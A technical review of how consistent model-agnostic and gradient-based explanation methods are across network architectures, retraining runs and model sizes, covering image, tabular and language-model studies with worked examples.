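Networks with different architectures usually get different explanations, even when they are about equally accurate. It is harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the architecture, because retraining a network also changes its explanations, as does rerunning LIME or KernelSHAP on an unchanged network. A comparison of architectures therefore needs to measure both effects as baselines, but few studies do.

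### Six image networks with frozen bodies

In *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Icaro Re Depaolini and Uri Hasson measured how well explanations agreed after retraining and between architectures. They asked whether networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images can reveal what people look at. They used 1,367 images with average ratings from 25 people.

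The study used six pretrained image networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3, and a ResNet-50 pretrained with Barlow Twins, a method that learns from unlabelled images. The numbers in the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet names are layer counts. The study kept the body of each network frozen and trained only a small new head on top, with 0.5 to 1.2 million weights. It trained ten heads per architecture, varying the starting weights and the split of images between training and testing.

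LIME divided each image into at most 150 patches and made 1,200 altered copies of it, in which each patch had a 70% chance of staying visible. The table compares the maps of the ten heads within each architecture. The correlations are Pearson, so they use the scores rather than their ranks. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in a network's outputs, across the altered copies, that LIME's linear fit reproduces.

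| Network body | LIME maps, correlation | LIME maps, top 5% (intersection over union) | LIME fit ($R^2$) | Grad-CAM maps, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Barlow Twins) | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| ResNet152 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| VGG19 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.85 |

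The most highlighted areas moved even though the correlations look high. Two areas of equal size share about 68% of their area when their intersection over union is 0.52, and about 56% when it is 0.39.

Agreement was much weaker between architectures. Correlations between LIME maps were low overall and highest between the two VGG networks. Re Depaolini and Hasson also used a form of occlusion that hides squares of 3, 17 and 65 pixels around every pixel and averages the effects. Correlations between those maps averaged near zero, except between the VGG networks (0.35), though they exceeded 0.5 for some images. Grad-CAM maps agreed moderately, but far less than within an architecture.

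The occlusion result lacks a baseline because the comparison did not measure how well the occlusion maps of two heads on the same body agree. It used only one head per architecture, since masking one image for all 60 networks took about two hours.

LIME's modest fit limits what its maps can show. They leave out roughly half of what the networks did with the altered copies. A poor fit also makes LIME noisier. If the copies count equally and patches disappear independently, two LIME runs on one unchanged network should have a correlation of about

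$$r \approx \frac{R^2/K}{R^2/K + (1-R^2)/n},$$

where $K$ is the number of patches and $n$ the number of copies. With 150 patches and 1,200 copies, this gives 0.86 for an $R^2$ of 0.44 and 0.92 for 0.60. Much of the variation between heads may therefore be sampling noise. Noise is a less likely cause of the low agreement between architectures, because Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps of each architecture before comparing them. If LIME drew new copies each time, the averages would have very little noise left.

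A larger problem is that the bodies were frozen. Ten heads on one body all use the same features, while heads on different architectures use features from separate pretraining runs. A second ResNet152 pretrained from different starting weights might also have produced different maps from the first. Without that comparison, the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of a new pretraining run.

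The predictions probably differed too. Average correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. Two sets of predictions that correlate with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.51 could correlate with each other anywhere from −0.36 to 0.99, and the study doesn't report the actual figure. Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks gave a correlation with the ratings of 0.73. Averaging ten heads of the best single architecture would have reached only about 0.67, which suggests that the architectures made noticeably different errors. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) showed that LIME's image explanations are linear in the model, so networks with different outputs should get different maps.

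Some of the networks had also learned different things. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality had a correlation of 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well from quality alone. The VGG networks seem to have done that. After Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while those of the other four networks still had correlations between 0.15 and 0.24. If the maps for VGG16 and DenseNet161 differ, each may still be accurate for its own network.

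### Convolutional networks and transformers

All six of those networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across an image and combine the results layer by layer. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention to combine information from all the patches, starting in the first layer. Explanations might differ most between these two families.

A small medical study found no sign of this. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, Poudel and Veksler (2026) trained three networks to detect lung cancer in CT scans: a convolutional network with six convolutional layers, a ResNet50 with a frozen pretrained body, and a vision transformer with eight layers. They ran LIME with 1,000 copies per scan and the same patches for every network.

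| Pair | Correlation of predictions | Correlation of LIME maps |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network and ResNet50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| ResNet50 and transformer | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Small convolutional network and transformer | 0.99 | 0.22 |

The two convolutional networks' explanations agreed with each other hardly more than with the transformer's. Poudel and Veksler concluded that the three networks reached nearly identical diagnoses through fundamentally different visual reasoning. Their experiment can't establish that, because they neither retrained a network nor ran LIME twice on the same one. CT scans also contain large dark areas where hiding a patch changes almost nothing, so the scores there are probably mostly noise, which lowers the correlation. ResNet50 was right on 98.6% of the test scans and the transformer on 93.8%, so their diagnoses differed on at least 4.8% of the scans.

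Earlier work on ordinary photographs found far more agreement. In *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021) ran LIME on 81 ImageNet classifiers, averaged the maps for each photograph, and measured how similar each network's maps were to the average. The cosine similarity was 0.85 for DenseNet161 and ResNet152, 0.82 for VGG16, 0.73 for GoogLeNet and 0.59 for AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network. Across all the networks, similarity rose with accuracy (correlation 0.81).

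These figures overstate how well any two networks agree, because an average map is closer to each network's map than the maps are to one another. If each map is made up of a shared part and an independent part, the similarity between two networks is roughly the product of their similarities to the average. That gives 0.72 for DenseNet161 and ResNet152, and 0.50 for DenseNet161 and AlexNet. Cosine similarity also tends to be higher than correlation when most scores are positive, because it doesn't subtract the mean. For example, two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and a correlation of about zero.

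The task probably also affects whether different architectures get the same explanations. Most ImageNet photographs show one main object, so the useful details for naming it are mostly in one place, whereas the authenticity of an image may depend on details anywhere in it. On bird photographs, Li and colleagues found that the map averaged across networks followed the bird's outline better than any single network's map did.

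More recent evidence from transformers is consistent with this. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explanation methods to ResNet-50 and seven networks from the transformer family, with about 9 to 88 million weights. Using 1,000 photographs, they checked how often the most highlighted point lay inside a box drawn around the object, which would happen about 60% of the time with a random point. RISE, one of the model-agnostic methods, hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the model's output.

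| Method | Model-agnostic? | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16, a standard transformer | Range over all eight networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Occlusion | Yes | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.66–0.96 |
| RISE | Yes | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.68–0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | No | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.55–1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | No | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.44–1.00 |

LIME varied least of all the methods that worked on every network. Grad-CAM failed on one kind of transformer, EfficientViT. EfficientViT's attention spreads information from every location across the whole image, so the last feature map no longer shows where anything is. Model-agnostic methods don't use that map, so they avoid this failure.

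But Nishankar and colleagues did not compare the maps of different networks with one another. The box fills 59% of the average photograph, so one network's map could peak on a dog's ear and another's on its tail, and both would count as hits. LIME was also very sensitive to small changes in the input, which would add to any difference between two networks' maps. On ResNet-50, its sensitivity score was 1.31, the worst of any method, compared with 0.33 for RISE. The methods also ranked differently from one network to another, with an average Spearman correlation of only 0.35 between two networks' rankings.

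### Trees, linear models and neural networks

For tabular data, the largest comparison is Thackshanaramana's study of 24 datasets with between 4 and 856 features. It covers logistic regression, which is a linear model, and four types of tree model. Three of these, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, build decision trees in sequence, while the fourth, random forest, averages many independent trees. Training each type of model on each dataset with three random seeds gave 360 models. The study kept only the test cases that all five types labelled the same way, 68% on average, and compared the rankings of features in 93,510 pairs of explanations.

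The mean Spearman correlation between explanations was 0.68 for two tree models and 0.42 for a tree model and logistic regression. It was below 0.5 in 35% of all pairs. For 200 people in a dataset on incomes, the main features in XGBoost's explanations were consistently marital status, relationship and occupation, while those in logistic regression's were education, sex and age. Both models made the same prediction for each of these people, but an auditor looking for sex discrimination would have had cause for concern only with logistic regression.

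Not all of the variation lies between trees and linear models. The three sequential methods agreed with one another at 0.71 to 0.73, but with the random forest at only 0.59 to 0.61. A separate comparison added neural networks (multilayer perceptrons, whose size the paper doesn't give):

| | Linear | Tree | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Linear** | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| **Tree** | | 0.72 | 0.51 |
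| **Neural** | | | 0.55 |

Explanations from two neural networks had an agreement score of 0.55, compared with 0.51 between neural networks and models of a different kind. Replacing one neural network with another may therefore change the explanations almost as much as replacing it with a tree model. Thackshanaramana attributes the low agreement among neural networks to randomness in training, and concedes that it complicates the paper's main claim that the type of model determines the explanation.

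Averages over many people can hide these differences. When Brankovic and colleagues ranked features by their average SHAP scores over all adult inpatients, their neural network and XGBoost shared four of the top five. The two models differed more for individual patients. An administrative feature, such as length of stay, was the main reason for 37% of XGBoost's correct predictions of deterioration and 13% of the neural network's.

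### How much of the gap comes from the models?

Several features of Thackshanaramana's study may have widened the gap of 0.26 between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. In the study, two models make "the same prediction" if they assign the same label, so their probabilities, and therefore their explanations, may still differ.

The study also used different versions of SHAP for the two kinds of model. It explained logistic regression with KernelSHAP, using 1,000 samples, and the tree models with TreeSHAP, a fast version that uses the structure of the trees and so isn't model-agnostic. The paper describes TreeSHAP as a form of conditional SHAP, whereas KernelSHAP by default replaces absent features independently. In the example of the two income features, these two rules gave (½, ½) and (1, 0) for the same model. Because only the tree–linear comparisons mixed the two versions, part of the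 gap may come from disagreement between the methods.

The gap was much smaller under LIME, which treats all models alike. On five of the datasets, with 5,000 altered copies per case, agreement was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree and linear models, a gap of 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME fitting a linear model to everything, which makes tree models look more linear than they are. That is plausible, but removing the mismatch between SHAP versions would also have shrunk the gap. The two gaps also aren't strictly comparable, because the paper doesn't give the SHAP gap for those five datasets alone.

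The experiment Thackshanaramana considers most important used identical training data for all models on each of 20 datasets. Two XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, at 1.000 with no spread, while XGBoost and logistic regression agreed at 0.369. Thackshanaramana takes this as proof that chance in training explains none of the gap, but a more likely explanation is that the two XGBoost models were identical. XGBoost mainly uses its seed to pick random subsets of rows or features for each tree, and the usual default is to use them all, in which case the seed changes nothing. The agreement of 0.73 between XGBoost and LightGBM is a more informative baseline, and it still leaves a large gap under SHAP.

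### A theorem about interactions

Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem to explain why the gap should persist however much data is available. Two features interact if the effect of one depends on the other, as when each year of experience raises pay more for people with a degree. According to the theorem, if the true relationship contains any interaction, tree models must agree with one another more than with linear models, and adding interactions can never shrink the gap. The theorem's only exceptions are relationships with no interactions and types of model that can represent the same functions.

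In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value doesn't depend on the values of the other features. A tree model can learn an interaction between experience and education, so the Shapley value for experience will depend on education, and for some people this changes how the features rank. With enough data, tree models approach the same function, and therefore the same explanations.

This describes a real source of disagreement, but the theorem as stated is false, as two small examples show. In the first, a lender's true score is

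$$(3x_1^2 - 2) + x_2 + x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is −1, 0 or 1, $x_2$ is −3 or 3, and $x_3$ is −½ or ½, all independent and equally likely. The lender approves anyone with a positive score. There are no interactions. Tree models can learn this function exactly. The best linear fit is $x_2 + x_3$, because the effect of $x_1$ is the same on both sides of zero. Both models approve exactly the applicants with $x_2 = 3$. But for the applicant $(1, 3, ½)$ the Shapley values are (1, 3, ½) for the tree model and (0, 3, ½) for the linear one, so the second most important feature differs. Here a gap exists without any interaction.

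In the second example, the true score is $10x_1 + x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$, where each feature is −1 or 1. The tree model's Shapley values are $10x_1 + 0.05x_1x_2$ and $x_2 + 0.05x_1x_2$, and the linear model's are $10x_1$ and $x_2$. The score contains an interaction, but it is too weak to change the ranking for any input, so there is no gap.

The proof has a related flaw. To show that tree models converge on the same explanation, it relies on the claim that models with the same predictions must have the same Shapley values. That claim doesn't depend on the models being trees, so it would also apply to a tree model and a linear model with the same predictions, and there could be no gap between their explanations. The argument seems to work only because "prediction" sometimes means a label and sometimes a score.

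The second exception matters most for deep learning. Large neural networks and large collections of trees can both approximate almost any function, so the theorem predicts no lasting gap between them. The paper nevertheless presents the theorem as covering neural networks too. The low agreement of 0.51 must have other causes, such as limited data or different responses to altered inputs that never occur in the data. The paper's proposed reliability score averages the agreement between several models on one case and doesn't depend on the theorem.

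### Does the most stable architecture depend on the method?

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a ranking of architectures by explanation stability is valid only if it specifies the explanation method. They trained three convolutional networks with 18 to 24 million weights to classify chest X-rays into five classes. They first trained only a new final layer and then all the layers, and measured how much of the highlighted area stayed the same between the two phases. This tests how much further training changes each network's maps, but they did not compare maps between architectures. Both of their methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, use gradients and a network's internal feature maps, so neither is model-agnostic.

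ResNet50V2 was the least stable under both methods, with 0.52 and 0.38. The other two changed places:

| Class | LayerCAM: DenseNet201 | LayerCAM: InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++: DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++: InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Pneumonia | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| COVID-19 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
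| Lung opacity | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| **Weighted average** | **0.70** | **0.78** | **0.69** | **0.64** |

The reversal in the last row is weaker than it looks. In four of the five classes, the same network was more stable under both methods, and the order changes only for pneumonia. The averages give tuberculosis 53% of the weight, although it accounts for 4% of the X-rays. When every X-ray counts equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.02, which is negligible by Elangovan and Ting's own statistics.

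Re Depaolini and Hasson's results, which include the model-agnostic method LIME, support the same argument. When they retrained the heads, DenseNet161's Grad-CAM maps were less consistent than EfficientNetB3's (0.78 against 0.85), but its LIME explanations were more consistent (0.85 against 0.76).

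## Does consistency fall as networks get deeper or larger?

Experiments so far don't show that explanations become less consistent as networks grow, but they are too weak to rule it out. Most compare only a few networks, change the data along with the network, or use a measure that is already close to its lowest possible value. Theory doesn't settle the question either, because a larger network may compute a function that is harder to explain but also vary less from one training run to the next.

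### Depth, weights, input size and complexity

A "bigger" network may have more layers, more weights or more input features, or it may compute a more complicated function. These often increase together, but each has a different effect on an explanation method that uses only the network's outputs.

Extra layers matter to a model-agnostic method only if they change the function the network computes, and they can change it a great deal. For example, a layer of two ReLU units can turn a number $x$ between 0 and 1 into $2x$ if $x$ is at most ½, and into $2 - 2x$ otherwise. The graph of this function is a triangle. Adding a second identical layer produces two triangles, and ten layers produce 512, with 1,024 straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 ReLU units to compute the same function. Small differences also grow as they pass through the layers. Changing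 the first layer's output by 0.001 can change the output of the tenth by about 0.5. But a deep network doesn't have to behave like this. A block of layers in a ResNet adds a correction to its input, so if training makes the correction zero, the block changes nothing.

A network with more weights can represent more functions, so separate training runs could differ more. Adding input features affects the explanation method directly by increasing its sampling noise. A study that moves from small images to large ones may therefore find lower consistency even if the network's size has no effect.

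The complexity of the learned function matters especially for LIME, because its explanations are linear. If a review classifier predicts praise only when "not" and "bad" occur together, no sum of separate word scores can reproduce its outputs exactly. As a network learns more such interactions, LIME's fit gets worse and its scores vary more between runs. With Re Depaolini and Hasson's settings, if the share of variation that the fit captures drops from 0.60 to 0.20, the expected correlation between two runs on one unchanged network falls from 0.92 to 0.67. The exact LIME scores of two complicated networks may still agree, but this variation between runs would make the agreement hard to see.

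### Why wide networks may agree more

Wider networks may learn more similar functions. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image networks and language models of many widths. Width means the number of channels in each layer of an image network, or the length of the vector representing each word or word piece in a language model. As width grew, the networks' outputs on individual test examples and their internal features converged. The variance from the random starting weights was inversely proportional to width.

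If the same holds on altered inputs, exact Shapley values should converge too. Two networks have outputs $m + s_1$ and $m + s_2$, where $m$ is the average over all possible starting weights and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the parts due to chance. Shapley values are linear in the model, so the two scores of feature $i$ differ by $\phi_i(s_1 - s_2)$. If the variance of the chance part falls as $1/N$ with width $N$, the typical distance between the explanations falls as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so quadrupling the width halves that distance.

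An experimenter could easily miss this improvement, because the sampling noise of KernelSHAP doesn't shrink with width. Suppose that two runs on one unchanged network are typically 0.15 apart:

| Width | Distance between exact explanations | Distance an experimenter would measure |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 512 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 2,048 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The true distance falls by three quarters, but the measured distance by only about a third.

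Vyas and colleagues found this convergence with µP, a rule for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width, but not with some other common rules. They also mostly trained networks on each example only once, and the gaps between widths could grow when training repeated the same data many times.

The width that networks needed depended on the task. For one full pass through CIFAR-5m, a set of five million small images, 128 channels were nearly enough. Networks needed about 512 channels for four passes through ImageNet, and a language model trained on Wikipedia articles needed vectors about 4,000 numbers long. Longer training raised the requirement. Some large language models were already wide enough by 2020, when GPT-3 used vectors of up to 12,288 numbers, but they also train for far longer on harder material. Vyas and colleagues did not compute any explanations. Coakley and Gundersen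 (2026) found that larger models were not systematically steadier, but that finding concerns performance, not individual outputs.

Vyas and colleagues found that the averaged outputs of many narrow networks still performed worse than one wide network. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between training runs, so the remaining difference must come from the width itself. Explanations of a small and a large network may therefore differ even if the explanations of each are very consistent under retraining.

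### Image networks with one to 121 layers

Watson and colleagues come closest to directly comparing networks of different depths. They retrained six kinds of neural network and explained them with SHAP. The table gives their consistency scores, which are based on separability and range from 0 to 1.

| Network | Data | Consistency | Accuracy on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected hidden layers | Digits | 0.07 | 98.1% |
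| One convolutional layer | Digits | 0.03 | 98.3% |
| One convolutional layer restricted to Gabor filters (striped patterns) | Digits | 0 | 95.0% |
| Two convolutional layers | Digits | 0.07 | 99.0% |
| ResNet18, 18 layers | Digits | 0 | 99.4% |
| DenseNet-121, 121 layers | Chest X-rays | 0.33 | 75.7% |

Watson and colleagues saw no "real link" between a network's size or depth and its consistency. The table supports this, as the scores don't steadily rise or fall with depth or number of weights. ResNet18 and a network with a single convolutional layer both scored 0, while the deepest network scored highest.

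The scores for digits are too close to the bottom of the scale to show that depth has no effect. Suppose the explanations of two networks form two bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier then has an accuracy of $\Phi(d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the consistency score is $2(1 - \Phi(d/2))$.

| Distance $d$ | Accuracy of the classifier | Consistency |
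|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.32 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.05 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.0001 |

Doubling the distance from 1 to 2 lowers the score by 0.30, but doubling it from 4 to 8 lowers it by only 0.05. Even if retraining moved ResNet18's explanations twice as far as the two-layer network's, the two scores would barely differ. The gap between 0.03 and 0.07 is also no larger than the variation within one network. The network with one ordinary convolutional layer scored 0.02 when only the order of the training images changed and 0.06 when only the random seed changed.

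DenseNet-121 scores high enough on the scale for a comparison, but its data and type of training were different. Watson and colleagues fine-tuned it from a pretrained network, so the runs began with largely the same weights. Such runs have less opportunity to diverge than runs from random weights, which may explain the higher score.

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's tests on larger image networks, the consistency of LIME explanations didn't track depth either. The explanations were hardly more consistent for ResNet152 than for VGG16. But the researchers retrained only the last part of each network, so we can infer little from this about what happens when a developer retrains all 152 layers.

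The starting weights mattered less for Apicella and colleagues' 20-layer image networks than for their shallower networks trained on tabular data. They do not attribute this to depth, because the networks differed in both data and architecture. Separating these causes would require training networks of several depths on the same dataset.

### Decision trees and smoother networks

Depth in a decision tree is closer to the complexity of the function than to the number of layers in a network. It is the number of questions between the top of the tree and an answer. A tree of depth 2 can combine at most two features in one decision, while a tree of depth 10 can combine ten and give up to 1,024 answers.

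Meyer and colleagues varied tree depth in a preliminary experiment on the HELOC credit dataset. They added random noise to the training data, retrained the trees and compared the top five features from LIME and SHAP. Shallower trees had more consistent explanations when the noise was small, but this advantage could disappear when the noise was larger.

Explanations were generally much more consistent for random forests than for single trees, although a forest averages many trees and is far larger. As forests got deeper, SHAP explanations mostly became less consistent, as expected, but LIME explanations were less consistent at depth 5 than in deeper forests. Meyer and colleagues also varied XGBoost's penalty on complexity. A stronger penalty made SHAP explanations more consistent, but the LIME results followed no clear pattern.

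Their neural networks provide a cleaner test of complexity because they all had the same depth and number of weights. On the life-expectancy data, making the networks smoother by replacing the sharp-cornered ReLU with the smoothest softplus function raised agreement on the top features and their signs from 0.59 to 0.69 for LIME and from 0.56 to 0.65 for KernelSHAP. A deeper network might therefore have less consistent explanations if its function is rougher, but an experimenter would have to measure the roughness rather than infer it from the number of layers.

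### LIME on four sizes of one language model

*The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* (Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues, 2024) compares four versions of the language model DeBERTaV3, with 22 to 304 million weights. Even the largest was small for its time. The study uses two datasets in which people have highlighted the words they consider important. The first, e-SNLI, asks whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The second, CoS-e, consists of commonsense questions with five possible answers.

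For 100 examples from each dataset, Heyen and colleagues used intersection over union to compare LIME's highest-scored words with the human highlights. They also measured comprehensiveness, which is how far the probability of the predicted answer drops when LIME's top words are removed, and combined the drops for the top 10%, 30% and 50% of words.

| Version | e-SNLI: accuracy | e-SNLI: overlap with people | e-SNLI: comprehensiveness | CoS-e: accuracy | CoS-e: overlap with people | CoS-e: comprehensiveness |
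|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.920 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.331 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Small | 0.922 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.336 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Base | 0.931 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.359 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Large | 0.932 | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.378 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Accuracy rose with size, but overlap with the human highlights did not. Random words would have scored roughly 0.10 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on CoS-e, so all four versions did better than chance. The rise in comprehensiveness is convincing only for CoS-e, because on e-SNLI the difference between the smallest and largest versions is about 1.5 times its standard error.

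Overlap with human highlights measures plausibility, not consistency. Suppose a person highlights five words, and LIME's top five for each of two models include two of them. The overlap is 2/8, or 0.25, for both models. The two top-five lists could be identical, or they could share no words if each includes a different pair of highlighted words. Flat scores in the table could therefore occur whether the four versions' explanations agree perfectly or not at all. Heyen and colleagues did not compare these explanations with one another or retrain any of the versions.

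They took the flat line as a sign that LIME increasingly misrepresents how larger models work, but they acknowledge that their comprehensiveness scores suggest the opposite. A simpler possibility is that the larger models became more accurate by using words that people don't highlight.

### Retrained language models

In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024), Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news reports. CamemBERT is a French language model with 110 million weights. Every run began with the same pretrained model. The random seed changed only the starting weights of a small new output layer, the order of the texts and the units that dropout switched off.

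The models Bogaert and colleagues trained had accuracies from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers selected the 100 most accurate, which did not differ significantly in accuracy, and compared their explanations of two short news texts. Explanations from two different models had a correlation of about 0.15 on one text and 0.42 on the other. Two of the models mainly highlighted punctuation and conjunctions in a passage, while a third highlighted nouns such as "government" and "European Union".

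A logistic regression with 19 hand-built features, such as the number of quotation marks and first-person pronouns, gave identical explanations every time but was less accurate, at 88.9%. Its small size probably doesn't explain this consistency. Like a support vector machine, a logistic regression converges on the same solution whatever the seed, and with a penalty on large weights it would do so even with a million features.

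Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which is not model-agnostic, so LIME or KernelSHAP might have given higher or lower correlations. Their two texts are also too few for a general estimate.

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) later showed how much consistency can vary when a model's size stays the same. They fine-tuned CamemBERT and its English counterpart, RoBERTa, 200 times for each task and again used relevance propagation. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others.

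In the simplest task, the models had to tell ten-word sentences containing "John" from the same sentences with "James". The explanations were almost perfectly consistent, because all the models relied on the name. Shuffling the words of every sentence lowered consistency slightly. In a third version, a random word replaced "James", so only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The correlation for that class dropped to about 0.7, since no word in the sentence was the reason for the prediction.

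Consistency differed most between two realistic tasks. Explanations were more consistent when the models sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and number theory than when they sorted French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest this is because the abstracts contain more telltale words, though the two sets also differ in length and language.

These are correlations with an average, so they overstate how well any two models agree, as Li and colleagues' figures for image networks did. A correlation of 0.7 with the average corresponds to about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between two models. Even so, agreement among models of the same size ranged from near-perfect to much lower, depending on the task. Comparing a small model on an easy task with a large one on a hard task could easily make an effect of the task look like an effect of size.

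### Shapley values for models that answer in text

Today's large language models pose two further problems for model-agnostic methods. Their output is text, which the methods have to turn into a number, and it often differs between runs of the same prompt.

If the provider reveals the model's probabilities, the number can be the probability of a particular next word. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) uses this probability and evaluates $2p + 1$ random subsets of a prompt with $p$ words or word pieces. For 100 pieces, that is 201 of about $10^{30}$ possible subsets. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) uses only the text of the model's answers. It removes parts of the prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the answer to the full prompt.

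This makes it harder to compare models with different styles. One model may reply to a list of symptoms with a single word, "malaria", and another with three paragraphs that mention malaria once. If removing a symptom changes the diagnosis, the first model's whole answer changes, but most of the second model's text may stay the same. The second model's scores will then probably be smaller, even if both models depend on the symptom equally. It is therefore safer to compare ranks than raw scores.

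*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how randomness in a model's answers affects Shapley values. In an ordinary calculation, the output for each subset of features appears in several scores, with a plus sign in some and a minus sign in others. These terms cancel, so the scores add up to the difference between the outputs with all features and with none. If the model generates a new answer each time a subset's output is needed, the terms no longer cancel.

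Suppose a prompt contains two symptoms. The output scores 0 with neither, 1 with both and 0.5 with only the second. With only the first, it scores 0.6 on one occasion and 0.4 on another. If the calculation for the first symptom uses 0.6 and the calculation for the second uses 0.4, then

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.6 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.4) = 0.55.$$

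The scores add up to 1.10 instead of 1.

Naudot and colleagues restore the correct total by storing the first answer for each subset and reusing it. In the example, the scores become (0.55, 0.45) if the stored value is 0.6, and (0.45, 0.55) if it is 0.4. Both pairs add up to 1, but they rank the symptoms in opposite orders, so running the explanation again with newly stored answers can reverse the ranking. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can make the model look less random than it is in use. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the noise, but each extra answer requires another query.

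The number of queries is already the main obstacle. The exact calculation for $n$ features needs $2^n$ queries if it stores answers and about $n2^n$ otherwise. Naudot and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini on prompts with 4 to 10 symptoms. Ten symptoms require 1,024 queries with storage and about 10,000 without, and 20 would require over a million even with storage.

They also tried a version that needs fewer queries, at most 64 for ten symptoms. It considers three neighbouring symptoms at a time and keeps the rest in the prompt. This approximates the full calculation but loses some of its guarantees. For example, two symptoms that contribute equally can get different scores because of their places in the list.

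A comparison between two language models therefore has to allow for randomness in both the answers and the choice of subsets. A researcher can estimate their combined effect by repeating the whole explanation on one unchanged model without reusing stored answers. If a larger model's answers vary more in wording, its explanations may look less consistent for that reason alone.

### Explaining a large model with a small one

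Querying large models is expensive, so researchers have started to explain them through smaller ones. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate that explaining 50 examples with LIME would take 50,000 queries to GPT-4o and cost more than $100. They instead run LIME or KernelSHAP on a cheap proxy model and use the result to explain the expensive one. This works only if models of different sizes respond similarly to missing words, so the method also indirectly tests consistency across sizes.

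They tested 12 language models from 2024, with 0.5 to 685 billion weights, on film-review sentences, exam questions and open questions. Each explanation used 1,000 altered copies. A proxy has to pass two checks:

1. For up to 50 inputs, the researchers compute an explanation from the proxy and one from the target model. They measure how well each predicts the target's outputs on altered copies, which they call fidelity. A statistical test then has to show that the proxy's explanations reach at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's own.
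2. For each new input, the proxy and the target must give the same answer. Otherwise the method does not use the proxy's explanation.

Proxy explanations achieved more than 90% of the fidelity at about 11% of the cost. For LIME explanations of GPT-4o, the cost fell by an average factor of 8.7 on film reviews but only 3.4 on exam questions.

This is encouraging evidence that language models of very different sizes can respond alike to altered inputs. But part of the result comes from selection, because the first check keeps only proxies that seem to reach the 90% mark and the second removes the inputs where the models differ most visibly.

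High fidelity also doesn't guarantee similar scores. Suppose the target model calls a review positive whenever at least two of three particular words are present. One explanation gives the words scores of (0.5, 0.3, 0.3) and another gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.3), and both predict "positive" when the scores of the words present add up to more than 0.55. Any two words add up to at least 0.6, and no single word exceeds 0.5, so both explanations predict every label correctly, but they differ on which word is most important. If fidelity means predicting labels, an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still give a user the wrong main reason. A measure based on the size of the errors would be stricter.

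*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about proxies. The paper studies self-explanations, which are a language model's own descriptions of why it gave an answer, rather than attributions. It covers 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Other models tried to predict each model's answers to slightly different questions, with and without its explanation. The explanations eliminated 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors.

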